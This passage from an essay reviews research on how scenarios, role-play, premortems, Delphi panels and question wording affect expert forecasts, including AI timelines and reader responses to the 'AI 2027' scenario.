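After a single scenario, the experts became more favourable to an investment that had proved useful in it and less favourable to one that had not. How much their advice changed depended on how confident they had been at the start. After several scenarios, overall confidence had hardly changed. At a port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, although 198 of 285 individual judgments had changed. At a state transport department, 189 of 343 judgments changed, but the distribution of votes across the confidence levels stayed about the same.

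Individual answers changed a lot, although the average did not. The direction of the advice also shifted somewhat, with the share of votes in favour of investing at the transport department falling from 80% to 73%. The study had no control group that skipped the workshop, so some of the changes may come from a day's discussion with colleagues or from answering the same questions twice. But experts were randomly assigned to scenarios, so the comparison between scenarios is fair, and it is the most relevant result for technology forecasts. It suggests that experts who consider a scenario of fast AI progress before a survey will give different answers from experts who consider one of stagnation. However, Phadnis and colleagues measured advice about investments, and an expert can sensibly recommend investing in a port as insurance against a future she thinks unlikely. Experts also came to prefer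 more flexible ways of making some investments, which is a reasonable response to seeing several possible futures even if their probability estimates stayed the same.

A single word in the instructions can determine how extreme the scenarios are. In a common method called Intuitive Logics, participants link causes into clusters and then state the two most extreme "yet still plausible" outcomes of each cluster. The two clusters that seem most uncertain and most important become the dimensions of four scenarios. Planners chose "plausible" hoping it would stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would.

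During the coronavirus pandemic, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" extreme values of outcomes such as British deaths from the virus. A second group did the same for the British housing market. Asking for "surprising" values produced more extreme answers, while the answers for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly. A follow-up analysis found that people understood those two words in much the same way. The study also varied the complexity of the clusters of causes behind the outcomes, which had no effect.

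The result suggests asking experts for a surprisingly early and a surprisingly late year for a milestone, as well as a plausible range. This could help widen their intervals, which tend to be too narrow. Intervals can also be too wide, though, so forecasters need to check how often real arrival dates fall outside them. Because people can confuse "plausible" with "probable", readers of a published scenario may think it will probably happen when the writer calls it plausible and means only that it could.

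### A capability stated as a condition

Some questions present a scenario and call for an estimate conditional on it. The 2025 pilot study mentioned earlier used such questions with superforecasters. Their median probability for a sharp acceleration in AI progress was 8% without a condition and 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

The rise from 8% to 18% resembles the results of Carroll and Tetlock, but the superforecasters were asked to assume that a certain capability exists, which would be strong evidence about the outcome. Carroll's students estimated the same event after imagining it, which gave them no new evidence about who would win. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who reported the pilot in the *International AI Safety Report*, name AI systems speeding up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030. A forecaster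 who accepts this should give a higher probability when told to assume that AI does better research than people.

We can work out what else such a forecaster must believe. Let A be the acceleration and C the capability. Then

P(A) = P(C) × P(A given C) + P(not C) × P(A given not C).

With 8% for P(A) and 18% for P(A given C), the remaining figure depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the capability is:

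| Probability of the capability | Implied chance of acceleration without it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 40% | 1.3% |

Every row is coherent, so the rise from 8% to 18% is not by itself a sign of bias. It is also fairly modest. In odds, 8% is about 0.087 to 1 and 18% is about 0.220 to 1, a ratio of 2.5. A forecaster who gives these two answers thinks the capability is 2.5 times as likely in a future with the acceleration as in one without it. If she believed that only automated research could cause such an acceleration, she would think it impossible without the capability. Her conditional estimate would have to be 8% divided by the probability of the capability, which is 40% if that probability is 20%.

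The 18% might still be higher than the condition justified, because forecasters were imagining a vivid scenario. A surveyor could test this by giving some forecasters the condition as a bare sentence and others the same condition inside a story. The story would have to avoid adding facts about AI, since these would change the condition.

The surveyor could also ask for the unconditional probability again after the "suppose that" question. A coherent forecaster would give 8% again unless the exercise brought up something new. If the median rose to 12%, some forecasters might have failed to drop the assumption, as Koehler's account predicts, or might have noticed a route to acceleration that they had overlooked. Asking them to write down any new reason would help distinguish these explanations, although people can invent a reason for a change of mind.

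### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is probably the most widely read scenario about AI timelines. It describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. In March 2027 the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. AI then takes over more and more of the research, and by about the end of that year it is far better than people at nearly everything. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control. Long supplements set out the forecasts behind the story, which cover computing power, timelines and the speed of later progress.

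The dates in the story were earlier than the writers' own 50% years. At publication, Kokotajlo's 50% year for AGI was 2028, and that of Eli Lifland, another of the five, was in the early 2030s. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the website saying that at publication they had thought 2027 the most likely year, but that their 50% years were somewhat later. Both can be true because a long tail of late dates puts the 50% year after the most likely one. Kokotajlo's 50% year of 2028 implies that he thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

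Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". His estimate had moved by about two years, but readers who thought he had predicted 2027 would have seen a three-year delay. They would also have thought his forecast had failed, although it had always allowed for later dates.

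Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast because a story must give one date for each event and cannot show a probability distribution. Each added detail also makes the story easier to picture but less probable, as in the conjunction fallacy. If readers take "plausible" to mean "probable", a disclaimer that the scenario is only one plausible path will do little to correct them.

Writing the scenario does not seem to have moved Kokotajlo's own forecast towards its dates. He says his 50% year was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by the time the scenario was published. He is only one person, and he was also following AI news throughout, but his case shows that even spending a year on a vivid story need not make the writer's timeline earlier.

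An advantage of specific dates and numbers is that people can check them. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. This conversion is rough because the scenario's progress speeds up as AI contributes to research, and a slow start would delay that contribution too.

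The grade is limited as evidence because the writers marked their own work, although they published the predictions before the outcomes and others can repeat the grading. The first year is also the least controversial part of the story, and doing well on it would not show that the later leap to superintelligence is likely. The grade does show that the quantitative predictions were for faster progress than occurred, as one would expect if a story with a single successful chain of events leaves out delays. The writers' later median estimates had already allowed for some of this slower progress.

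Nobody appears to have published a study of how the scenario changed its readers' timelines, with their probabilities measured before and after they read it. Existing surveys can't isolate this effect. The latest round of ESPAI took place in December 2024, before the scenario was published, and a later round would mix the scenario's effect with that of everything else that has happened in AI since. Comparing readers with non-readers would not work either, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to read such a story.

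An experiment could randomly assign AI researchers to read the narrative of *AI 2027*, only its data and arguments, an equally detailed story of slow progress, or nothing. Each group would estimate the probability of the same milestone by 2030, 2035 and 2045, at the start and again a month later. If the arguments alone shifted estimates as far as the narrative did, the researchers would probably have learned something from the reasoning. If the arguments alone had no effect, but the two stories shifted estimates equally far in opposite directions, the change would have come mostly from which story the researchers happened to read.

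## Experiments in which forecasters take a role or look back from the future

Researchers have also tested four ways of changing a forecaster's point of view, mostly on disputes and everyday tasks. Suppose Ana works for a robotics company and wants to know whether a rival will launch a laundry robot by 2030. She could try to think as the rival's chief executive would, or have colleagues play its managers and investors and see what they decide. She could judge the plans as a detached observer. Or she could imagine that it is already 2030 and the robot is on sale, and explain how that happened.

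### Thinking as another person would

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, used nine real conflicts to test the common negotiation advice to consider the other side's point of view. Forecasters thought about how the people involved would see the situation, then predicted what those people would decide. The 27 naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were right in 31% of their 101 forecasts, and 103 second-year university students were right in 33% of 107. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

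With about 100 forecasts per group, luck alone can easily move a hit rate by four or five percentage points, so neither group clearly beat guessing. *Role Thinking* nevertheless reports a "small improvement" in the journal's abstract, but a "lack of improvement" in the version in the University of Pennsylvania's repository. The repository's wording fits the figures better.

*Role Playing*, a handbook chapter by Armstrong (2001), describes an earlier experiment with the same result. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two conflicts and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision makers' perspective. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who knew nothing about the roles.

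The trouble may be that people know too little about the person they are imagining. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments on predicting what other people think, feel or prefer. Trying to take the other person's perspective did not make predictions more accurate overall, but talking to the person did. ACCA's *A matter of perspective*, a magazine article for accountants, relays the plausible explanation that thinking carefully about the other side's view magnifies any mistake you have already made about it. Ana would probably learn more by asking one of the rival's engineers than by imagining herself as one.

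### Acting the part with others

People forecast the outcome of a conflict much better when they act it out. In simulated interaction, each participant takes a role, the group plays the situation through, and its decision serves as the forecast. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared this method with students' unaided judgment and with the predictions of game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically.

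One of his cases was a nurses' pay dispute. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They read their roles before they read about the dispute, put on name badges and arranged their own meetings. If they had not agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, a rule that mimicked a new employment law. Afterwards each player chose from a list the decision the group had reached or would probably have reached with more time. Most of the players were students with no special knowledge of the dispute.

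In a follow-up, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts to five of the earlier ones. The percentages of correct forecasts were:

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
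| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer offers to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers at a steel company argue over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
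| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Simulated interaction was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of its being more accurate in all eight would be 1/2⁸, about 0.4%. Many of its forecasts were still wrong, including most of those for the artists' conflict and the telephone companies' conflict. When Green combined the forecasts for each conflict, he got the right answer in seven of the eight.

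Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be, and their answers suggest that few people would have guessed this result. The median answers were 30% for students' judgment, 40% for simulated interaction and 50% for game theorists.

Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict unfolds through moves and countermoves, which are hard to think through but easy to act out. Another drug company case suggests that acting matters even when only one side is played. The American company Upjohn had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that government scientists wanted to ban. Of 71 people who said what they would do as individuals, only 2% would have kept marketing the drug and fought the ban. Armstrong had 83 groups play the company's board, and 76% of them chose to fight, as Upjohn did. He also asked 64 people, mostly economists, to predict the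 decision, and only 34% expected the board to fight.

A separate study of the same case comes close to isolating the effect of meeting as a group. Brief and colleagues asked 44 people to play a board member who could not attend the meeting and to send in a vote, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. When participants in the study met and played the board, no board withdrew it.

Role-play can also produce probabilities. Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions and using the share that end in a given decision as its probability. In one of his cases, a journal's editors were negotiating royalties with their publisher. The talks failed in 42% of the role-play forecasts, while 12% of the people who gave an opinion expected failure. The real talks failed, so the two figures, treated as probabilities of failure, have squared errors of 0.34 and 0.77. Armstrong was one of the real negotiators,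 and he had confidently expected an agreement.

The instructions given to role-players can also change the result. Armstrong cites research in which people told to act as they themselves would in the situation behaved quite differently from people told to act as they thought the real person would. Since nobody knows which instruction produces better forecasts, he recommends running some sessions with each and trusting the forecast less if the two sets of results differ.

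### Objections to the conflict studies

Researchers may pick conflicts because the outcome surprised them, which would make ordinary judgment look worse than it is. Armstrong had raised this problem himself, and in a later defence of Green's work, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he checked whether role-play helped only in the surprising cases. It cut the error rate by 48% in the three easiest conflicts and by 50% in the three hardest, which is reassuring, although six conflicts are few. The football dispute is a cleaner test because Armstrong and a colleague described it before negotiations began. Role-players reached a strike 60% of the time, while 27% of opinions predicted one. In July 1982, well before the players went on strike, a newspaper published Armstrong's forecast that they would.

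Green's second study addresses a related complaint, that he had chosen conflicts unsuited to game theory. He picked the three new conflicts to match the kinds game theorists had analysed. The game theorists were more accurate on these, at 39%, but simulated interaction reached 63%.

The methods also differed in how long they took: students who judged the steel company's decision spent 15 minutes on average, while some groups acted it out for an hour. The extra time does not seem to explain the gap in accuracy, because game theorists who spent at least 40 minutes on a forecast were right 30% of the time, and those who spent less were right 34% of the time. Discussion alone does not seem to explain it either, since it did not make the forecasts of Armstrong's 48 pairs more accurate.

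Very few people did this research, which is a more awkward problem. Armstrong and his colleagues collected 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in Green's 2002 paper, and Armstrong had arranged for the journal to accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers. Armstrong invites someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. Until a sceptic does so, the size of role-playing's advantage is less certain than it appears from the table.

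*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*, a student's 2016 summary of a commentary by the forecasting researcher George Wright, reports the objection of another critic, Bolton, that designing a good role-play already takes some game theory. If so, role-playing and game theory are partly complementary, but a manager choosing between them would still want to know that role-playing forecasts conflicts better.

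Role-playing seems to lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University have acted out the convention at which an American party chooses its presidential candidate. In the 12 contests up to 1984 for which opinion polls were available, the students and the polls were each right eight times. AI development involves laboratories, governments, investors and chip makers, so it resembles a convention more than a pay dispute.

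### When a role distorts the evidence

Taking a side can distort people's forecasts of outcomes they do not control. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) randomly assigned 149 students to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. Everyone read the same evidence and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. They then predicted how a real court had decided, and a correct answer earned €5. Of the prosecution interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns. The prosecution interns put the probability that the accused had taken the money at 66% on average, and the defence interns put it at 50%.

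German judges who had read the same material voted to convict, so the prosecution interns were more accurate. But the prosecution interns had no better information than the defence interns, who would have been more accurate if the judges had voted to acquit. Carroll's students who imagined Carter winning the election were lucky in the same way, because he won.

Engel and Glöckner then offered 92 new participants €100 for a correct prediction, payable in one case out of ten. The gap was 16 points, about as large as before. Neither experiment is strong evidence alone, and the second result was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded seven people whose prediction differed from their own verdict. A rough pooling of all participants in both experiments gives a gap of 15 points (95% interval: 2 to 27).

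To find the source of the bias, Engel and Glöckner had participants rate similar pieces of evidence in unrelated stories before the case, and the evidence itself afterwards, on a scale from −500 to 500. On average, prosecution interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points, and defence interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55. Ratings of evidence that helped their own side barely changed. Once the researchers accounted for these changes, the effect of the role disappeared. Participants who took longer over their prediction showed no clear bias, but they chose their own pace, so making people slow down might not help.

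Roles can also change numerical forecasts. In a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, people who saw identical figures made different forecasts depending on whether they were acting as cost analysts or sales analysts. Statman and Tyebjee obtained similar results in 1985.

Babcock and colleagues found that outcomes in a law case depended on when people learned which side they were on. In their experiment, 47 pairs learned before reading the case and another 47 pairs learned afterwards. Armstrong therefore recommends assigning roles first in simulated interaction. The resulting bias is useful there because real opponents also read the evidence as partisans. Someone estimating when a machine will work should instead weigh the evidence before taking any side, since the machine's arrival does not depend on how an advocate reads the evidence.

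### Estimating as a critic or an onlooker

Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, asked people for a numerical estimate and then for a second one from the perspective of someone they often disagree with. In five experiments with 6,425 people, the average of the two estimates was more accurate when people took this perspective than when they guessed again as themselves or answered as someone they usually agree with.

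The arithmetic shows why disagreement can help. If the two estimates have errors e₁ and e₂, the squared error of their average is

((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − (e₁ − e₂)²/4.

The last term grows with the distance between the estimates, so a second estimate is most useful when it differs a lot from the first without being much less accurate. Suppose the right answer is 60% and Ben says 45%. He then answers as a colleague he often argues with, and says 80%. The average is 62.5%, which is closer to the right answer than either estimate. But if he had said 20% in that role, the average would be 32.5%, which is further off than his first answer.

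Unlike role thinking, this doesn't require Ben to portray his colleague correctly. He only needs a reason to consider another answer. For a milestone, an optimist would presumably imagine a sceptic and vice versa, so the exercise should pull their timelines together more than it moves the whole group earlier or later. We don't know whether it would also make their timelines more accurate, because the experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

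In *Perspectives on Prediction*, Buehler, Griffin and colleagues (2012) asked some people to picture themselves doing an upcoming task as an onlooker would see them, and others to picture it through their own eyes. In four studies, the people who took the onlooker's viewpoint predicted later completion and were less over-optimistic. They also thought more about obstacles and less about their plans. Taking an onlooker's viewpoint differs from Kahneman and Lovallo's outside view, which requires looking up how similar tasks turned out.

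The later predictions were better because people usually finish their own tasks later than they expect. An expert who forecasts a whole field is already an observer of most of the work, so the exercise may have little bias to correct. If her original date was too late, moving it later would make it less accurate.

### Explaining an outcome as if it had happened

In prospective hindsight, a person assumes that a future outcome has already happened and explains why. This changes two things at once, since it moves the person to a later date and also makes the outcome certain. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, varied them separately. With Ana's robot, the four versions might read:

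| | Outcome certain | Outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Looking back | It is 2036 and the robot exists. Why? | It is 2036 and you don't know whether the robot exists. Why might it? |
| Looking forward | The robot will exist by 2036. Why? | The robot may exist by 2036. Why might it? |

People wrote longer explanations when they took the outcome as certain, and specific events made up a larger share of their reasons. Whether they looked ahead to the outcome or back on it made no difference. Telling Ana that the robot will exist should therefore prompt about as much detail as asking her to look back from 2036.

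This study is the source of a popular claim about premortems, in which a team about to start a project imagines that the project has failed badly and its members write down why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who developed the method, cited the study in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. He wrote that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

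But Mitchell and colleagues did not compare the reasons people gave with later events, so their results cannot show that people identified more of the correct ones. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10, a 30% increase, may still have missed the most important one.

A longer list of reasons can still change a probability estimate. Support theory and Koehler's account of imagined outcomes both predict that a premortem will lower confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later tested this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. People assessed a plan for a flu epidemic by doing a premortem, criticising the plan, listing its pros and cons, or listing only its cons. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan the most.

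Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident to begin with, which the experiment did not check. Suppose a premortem cuts a team's estimate of success from 80% to 60%. If q is the share of such plans that succeed, the expected Brier scores are

q × 0.2² + (1 − q) × 0.8² before, and q × 0.4² + (1 − q) × 0.6² after.

The two are equal when q is 70%. The premortem improves the forecast if fewer than 70% of such plans succeed and harms it if more do. A premortem may still be worthwhile even when the team's original confidence was right, because the team can use its list of reasons for failure to fix the plan. A surveyed researcher who only has to state a probability gets no such benefit.

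In backward planning, the planner imagines the finished task and works through the required steps in reverse order. *Backward Planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) compared this with planning forwards and with giving no instruction about the order. In all four experiments, backward planners predicted that they would need longer. The fourth experiment also recorded when people finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less over-optimistic.

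Wiese and colleagues found signs that working backwards drew people's attention to obstacles and interruptions, and sometimes to steps they had overlooked. This may be why assuming success, unlike imagining success in Carroll's experiments, did not bring the predicted date forward. What people list along the way may matter more than whether they start from success or failure. An expert who works back from a milestone could similarly notice that it needs a cheap sensor nobody makes yet. But a student planning an essay knows roughly which steps it takes. Part of the uncertainty about a new technology comes from steps nobody knows about yet, and working backwards cannot uncover a technical problem that no one has met.

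### Role-play exercises on AI futures

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe a game in which participants play people and organisations that shape AI, and decide how to develop, use and govern it. They had tested it at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. It is meant to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures.

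Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game, by then called Intelligence Rising. Races between players tended to destabilise the game's world. Players often made international agreements, which then came under strain, and cybersecurity was repeatedly important. These findings are based on the facilitators' observations over four years. They include no probabilities that could be scored, and they do not show whether playing changed the participants' timelines.

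The success of simulated interaction only weakly supports using such games as forecasts. Green's players acted out small disputes that had already ended, with the names disguised where necessary, so he could compare their decisions with the real ones. An AI game has more parties and no known outcome. Its sessions also share their designers' assumptions about the technology, so the same result in 43 sessions is less informative than 43 independent forecasts would be. Playing a role may also affect how players interpret later news, as it affected how the interns interpreted the evidence in court.

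Games are better suited to the narrower task of forecasting the decisions on which a milestone depends. The milestone's overall probability is then the average of its probabilities under each possible decision, weighted by how likely that decision is. Suppose Ana's robot depends partly on whether investors pay for a large testing centre, and she thinks there is a 60% chance they will. She gives the robot a 60% chance of existing by 2036 if they do and 35% if they don't, which makes 50% overall. She then has ten groups act out the negotiations, and the investors agree in eight of them. If she raises the chance of funding to 80%, her estimate for 2036 rises only to 55%.

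The exercise would matter more if the project depended almost entirely on the money. If its chances were 80% with the investors' money and 5% without it, the same change would raise her estimate from 50% to 65%. In both cases she still has to judge for herself how likely the robot is to work once it has funding, because ten groups negotiating as investors and engineers cannot find out whether a robot hand can grip a wet sock.

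## Technology foresight studies and the expert's own position

The court experiment could isolate the effect of a role because the researchers assigned the roles at random. Technology surveys don't have this random assignment, because the experts already have roles. Suppose Ana works for a robotics company and Carla reviews grant applications for a ministry. If Ana expects a laundry robot sooner than Carla does, her job may have swayed her. She may also know something Carla doesn't, or have taken the job because she already thought the robot was close.

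Most of the evidence on such differences comes from technology foresight, the surveys and interviews that governments and companies use to plan research.

### Delphi panels and expert elicitations

The RAND Corporation designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to draw on a group's knowledge without the social pressure of a meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four defining features: panelists answer anonymously, they do so over several rounds, they see a summary of the others' answers between rounds, and the organisers average the final answers. In the classical version, panelists first suggest which issues matter, and the organisers turn these into questions. After each round, the organisers report the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers. They may ask anyone outside that range to explain why, again anonymously. The rounds stop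 when the answers settle.

Answers usually converge, but convergence alone does not improve the group's forecast. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer 2032, 2040 and 2060, learn that the median is 2040, and each move halfway toward it. Their new answers are 2036, 2040 and 2050. The spread has halved, from 28 years to 14, but the median is still 2040 and would be however far they moved toward it. The group's forecast can improve only if someone finds a reason to move past 2040.

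In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw other panelists' arguments changed their estimates less than people who saw only averages, but when they did change, they tended to move toward the right answer. Other studies found that showing panelists only averages worked no better than asking them to answer again, and sometimes worked worse.

Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions, two in which they were less accurate and two ties. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so the count is weaker evidence about experts forecasting a technology. In a result directly relevant to timelines, Parenté and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the rounds when panelists predicted when an event would occur, but not when they predicted whether it would.

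*A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, 2022) found that the organisers of these surveys, which averaged about 2,000 participants, seldom asked for reasons and had trouble summarising those they did collect. This may be because the organisers also needed to show that many experts had taken part.

An expert elicitation asks for probabilities instead of a single best guess. *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations* (Bistline, 2015) describes it as a structured, formal process for collecting estimates of uncertain quantities, and uses it to estimate the future performance of gas turbines. An expert might give one efficiency that turbines have a 90% chance of exceeding and another that they have a 10% chance of exceeding. Modellers can then use the expert's distribution instead of making one up.

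### Who expects a technology sooner

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied the German technology Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998, in which participants rated their own expertise. Participants who rated themselves higher were more optimistic. Among those with top ratings, experts working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised at all.

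Tichy attributes this to experts' involvement in the work and their underestimating how hard it is to implement and spread a technology. The pattern was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and organisational ones. That fits the explanation, because a new way of organising work depends less on a technical breakthrough than on people agreeing to adopt it.

AI researchers' forecasts also vary with the conferences they attend. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at two general AI conferences and one devoted to human-level AI. They asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. Those at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. Students, academics, researchers, engineers and executives did not differ significantly from company founders on the 50%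 year, but with only 157 respondents across the six occupations, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People with more expertise do not always predict earlier dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe a survey by Walsh, which asked respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The median answer was 2065 among AI researchers, 2061 among robotics specialists, and 2039 among online readers of an article about a poker-playing program. The readers knew less about AI on average, but they had chosen to read about one of its successes.

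Experts' hopes, as well as their jobs, can affect their estimates. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies and found that panelists gave higher probabilities to desirable developments than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The difference shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear. Averaging cannot remove it when the whole panel hopes for the same thing, so Ecken and colleagues propose calculating after the survey how much desirability affected the results.

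### Knowledge, self-selection or bias

Suppose specialists in laundry robots estimate a 62% chance that one will exist by 2035, and other engineers estimate 46%. The specialists may have seen working prototypes, in which case the others are too pessimistic. Or the specialists may be too optimistic because their careers depend on the robot.

The same gap can appear without anyone learning anything or being swayed by self-interest. Take 100 young engineers, half of whom think the chance is 70% and half 30%. If 20 of the optimists go to work on laundry robots but only 5 of the pessimists do, the specialists' average is

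(20 × 70% + 5 × 30%) / 25 = 62%,

and the average of the 75 others is 46%. The average of all 100 is still 50%. A surveyor who asked only specialists would get a figure 12 points higher, although nobody had changed their mind.

Tichy's comparison of business and academic experts helps a little to separate the effects of knowledge and self-interest on estimates, since both groups rated their knowledge highly but had different things to gain. Their knowledge may still have differed, because a company engineer may know about a product that no academic has seen.

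The link between desirability and probability could also arise without wishful thinking, because people put money and effort into technologies they want. A desirable technology may therefore really be more likely than an undesirable one that is equally difficult. Comparing panelists who want a technology with panelists who don't want the same technology would avoid this problem. But if the gap between the groups' estimates shrank over the rounds, that would not prove that anyone had overcome wishful thinking, because any two groups that move toward the same median get closer together.

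It is also unclear what self-ratings measure. Tichy considers them an appropriate way to select experts. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which self-ratings seemed to have some validity and four that found no relationship with objective expertise. If people who rate themselves highly are just more confident in general, they may also be more confident about the technology.

Reviewers also disagree about how much real expertise helps. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of how people forecast new health technologies, says research suggests that expertise improves accuracy. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are better at assessing the present than at predicting change.

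Only outcomes can show whether experts' optimism reflects knowledge or bias. Rowe and Wright mention interviews in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, while the survival rate of new businesses was as low as 33%. Even if the other 20% had all said 0%, the average estimate would have been at least 56% (0.8 × 70%). Unless the businesses in the sample were unusually promising, their owners were too optimistic by at least 23 points on average. But they were judging their own firms, and most researchers who forecast a milestone have less at stake.

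Tichy recommends panels that mix levels of expertise, kinds of knowledge and employers. A mixed panel dilutes any bias among specialists and includes pessimists whom self-selection may have kept out. But if specialists are optimistic because they know more, a mixed panel dilutes the best answers.

### The wording of statements and scales

Rowe and Wright knew of only one study of how wording affects Delphi panels. In 1971, Salancik and colleagues found that panelists agreed more in their first answers when questions were of medium length. People imagine different events when a question is very short, and have too much to take in when it is very long.

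*Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys* (Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues, 2021) found that abstract language and long questions made answers less extreme and less varied. The study used 32,000 observations. These came from 33 Delphi studies and almost 2,000 experts, according to Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*.

This differs slightly from what we expected from construal level theory. If abstract wording only made events seem less probable, every timeline would move later. If it instead pulls answers toward the middle of the scale, it lowers an estimate of 80% and raises one of 10%. The timeline then becomes flatter, with an earlier 10% year, a later 90% year and almost the same 50% year.

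The two studies also show why agreement among experts is a poor test of whether a question is clear. Salancik's panelists may have agreed because the question was clear, while the experts in the larger study may have given similar answers because the statement was too vague for anyone to risk an extreme answer. Andersen (2023), in *Constructing Delphi statements for technology foresight*, reviewed the literature and still found a gap in research on how respondents understand the statements they judge.

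Even experienced engineers can interpret the same task differently. For *Quantifying Intra-Organisational Risks*, Anderson, Walls and colleagues interviewed engineers at Scottish Power Generation about how they estimate the chance that equipment will fail. One engineer thought of three pieces of equipment running for 20 years without incident as 60 years of operation, and another thought of it as 20. If each piece has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the first interpretation gives a 0.99⁶⁰ = 55% chance of no failure and the second gives 0.99²⁰ = 82%. The engineers also knew that their estimates affected which plants received investment, although the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited this.

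Anderson and colleagues then gave a questionnaire to company staff and to part-time business students with jobs. Of the 180 staff they approached, 27% replied, as did 70% of the 150 students. Everyone answered the same questions in several formats. One question asked for the chance that China would win a medal in a randomly chosen event at the 2012 Olympics. On the two scales with verbal labels, the students tended to choose the word "expected", even though it stood for very different probabilities on each scale.

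People did worst when they wrote down a probability without a scale. The mean squared error on the Olympics question was then 1.56, compared with 0.045 to 0.058 with the three scales. But the squared error of a probability can't exceed 1, so the figure exaggerates how badly they judged the event. Some people may have written a percentage where the calculation needed a fraction.

The company staff and the students gave broadly similar answers. The researchers wanted topics on which both groups were equally qualified, so they asked nothing about power stations. The results therefore show that labels can sway people who assess risks as part of their job, but they don't show how much labels change those people's answers within their own specialty. ESPAI also labels a number when it calls 50% "an even chance", but that label matches the number.

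Asking people for a total instead of separate probabilities can reduce overconfidence. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley in which students answered general-knowledge questions. The students were overconfident when they gave the probability that each answer was right, but accurate when they estimated how many they had got right overall. A survey of AI researchers could ask how many of 32 milestones will be feasible within ten years, and compare the answer with the sum of the 32 separate probabilities.

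### Interviews and online forms

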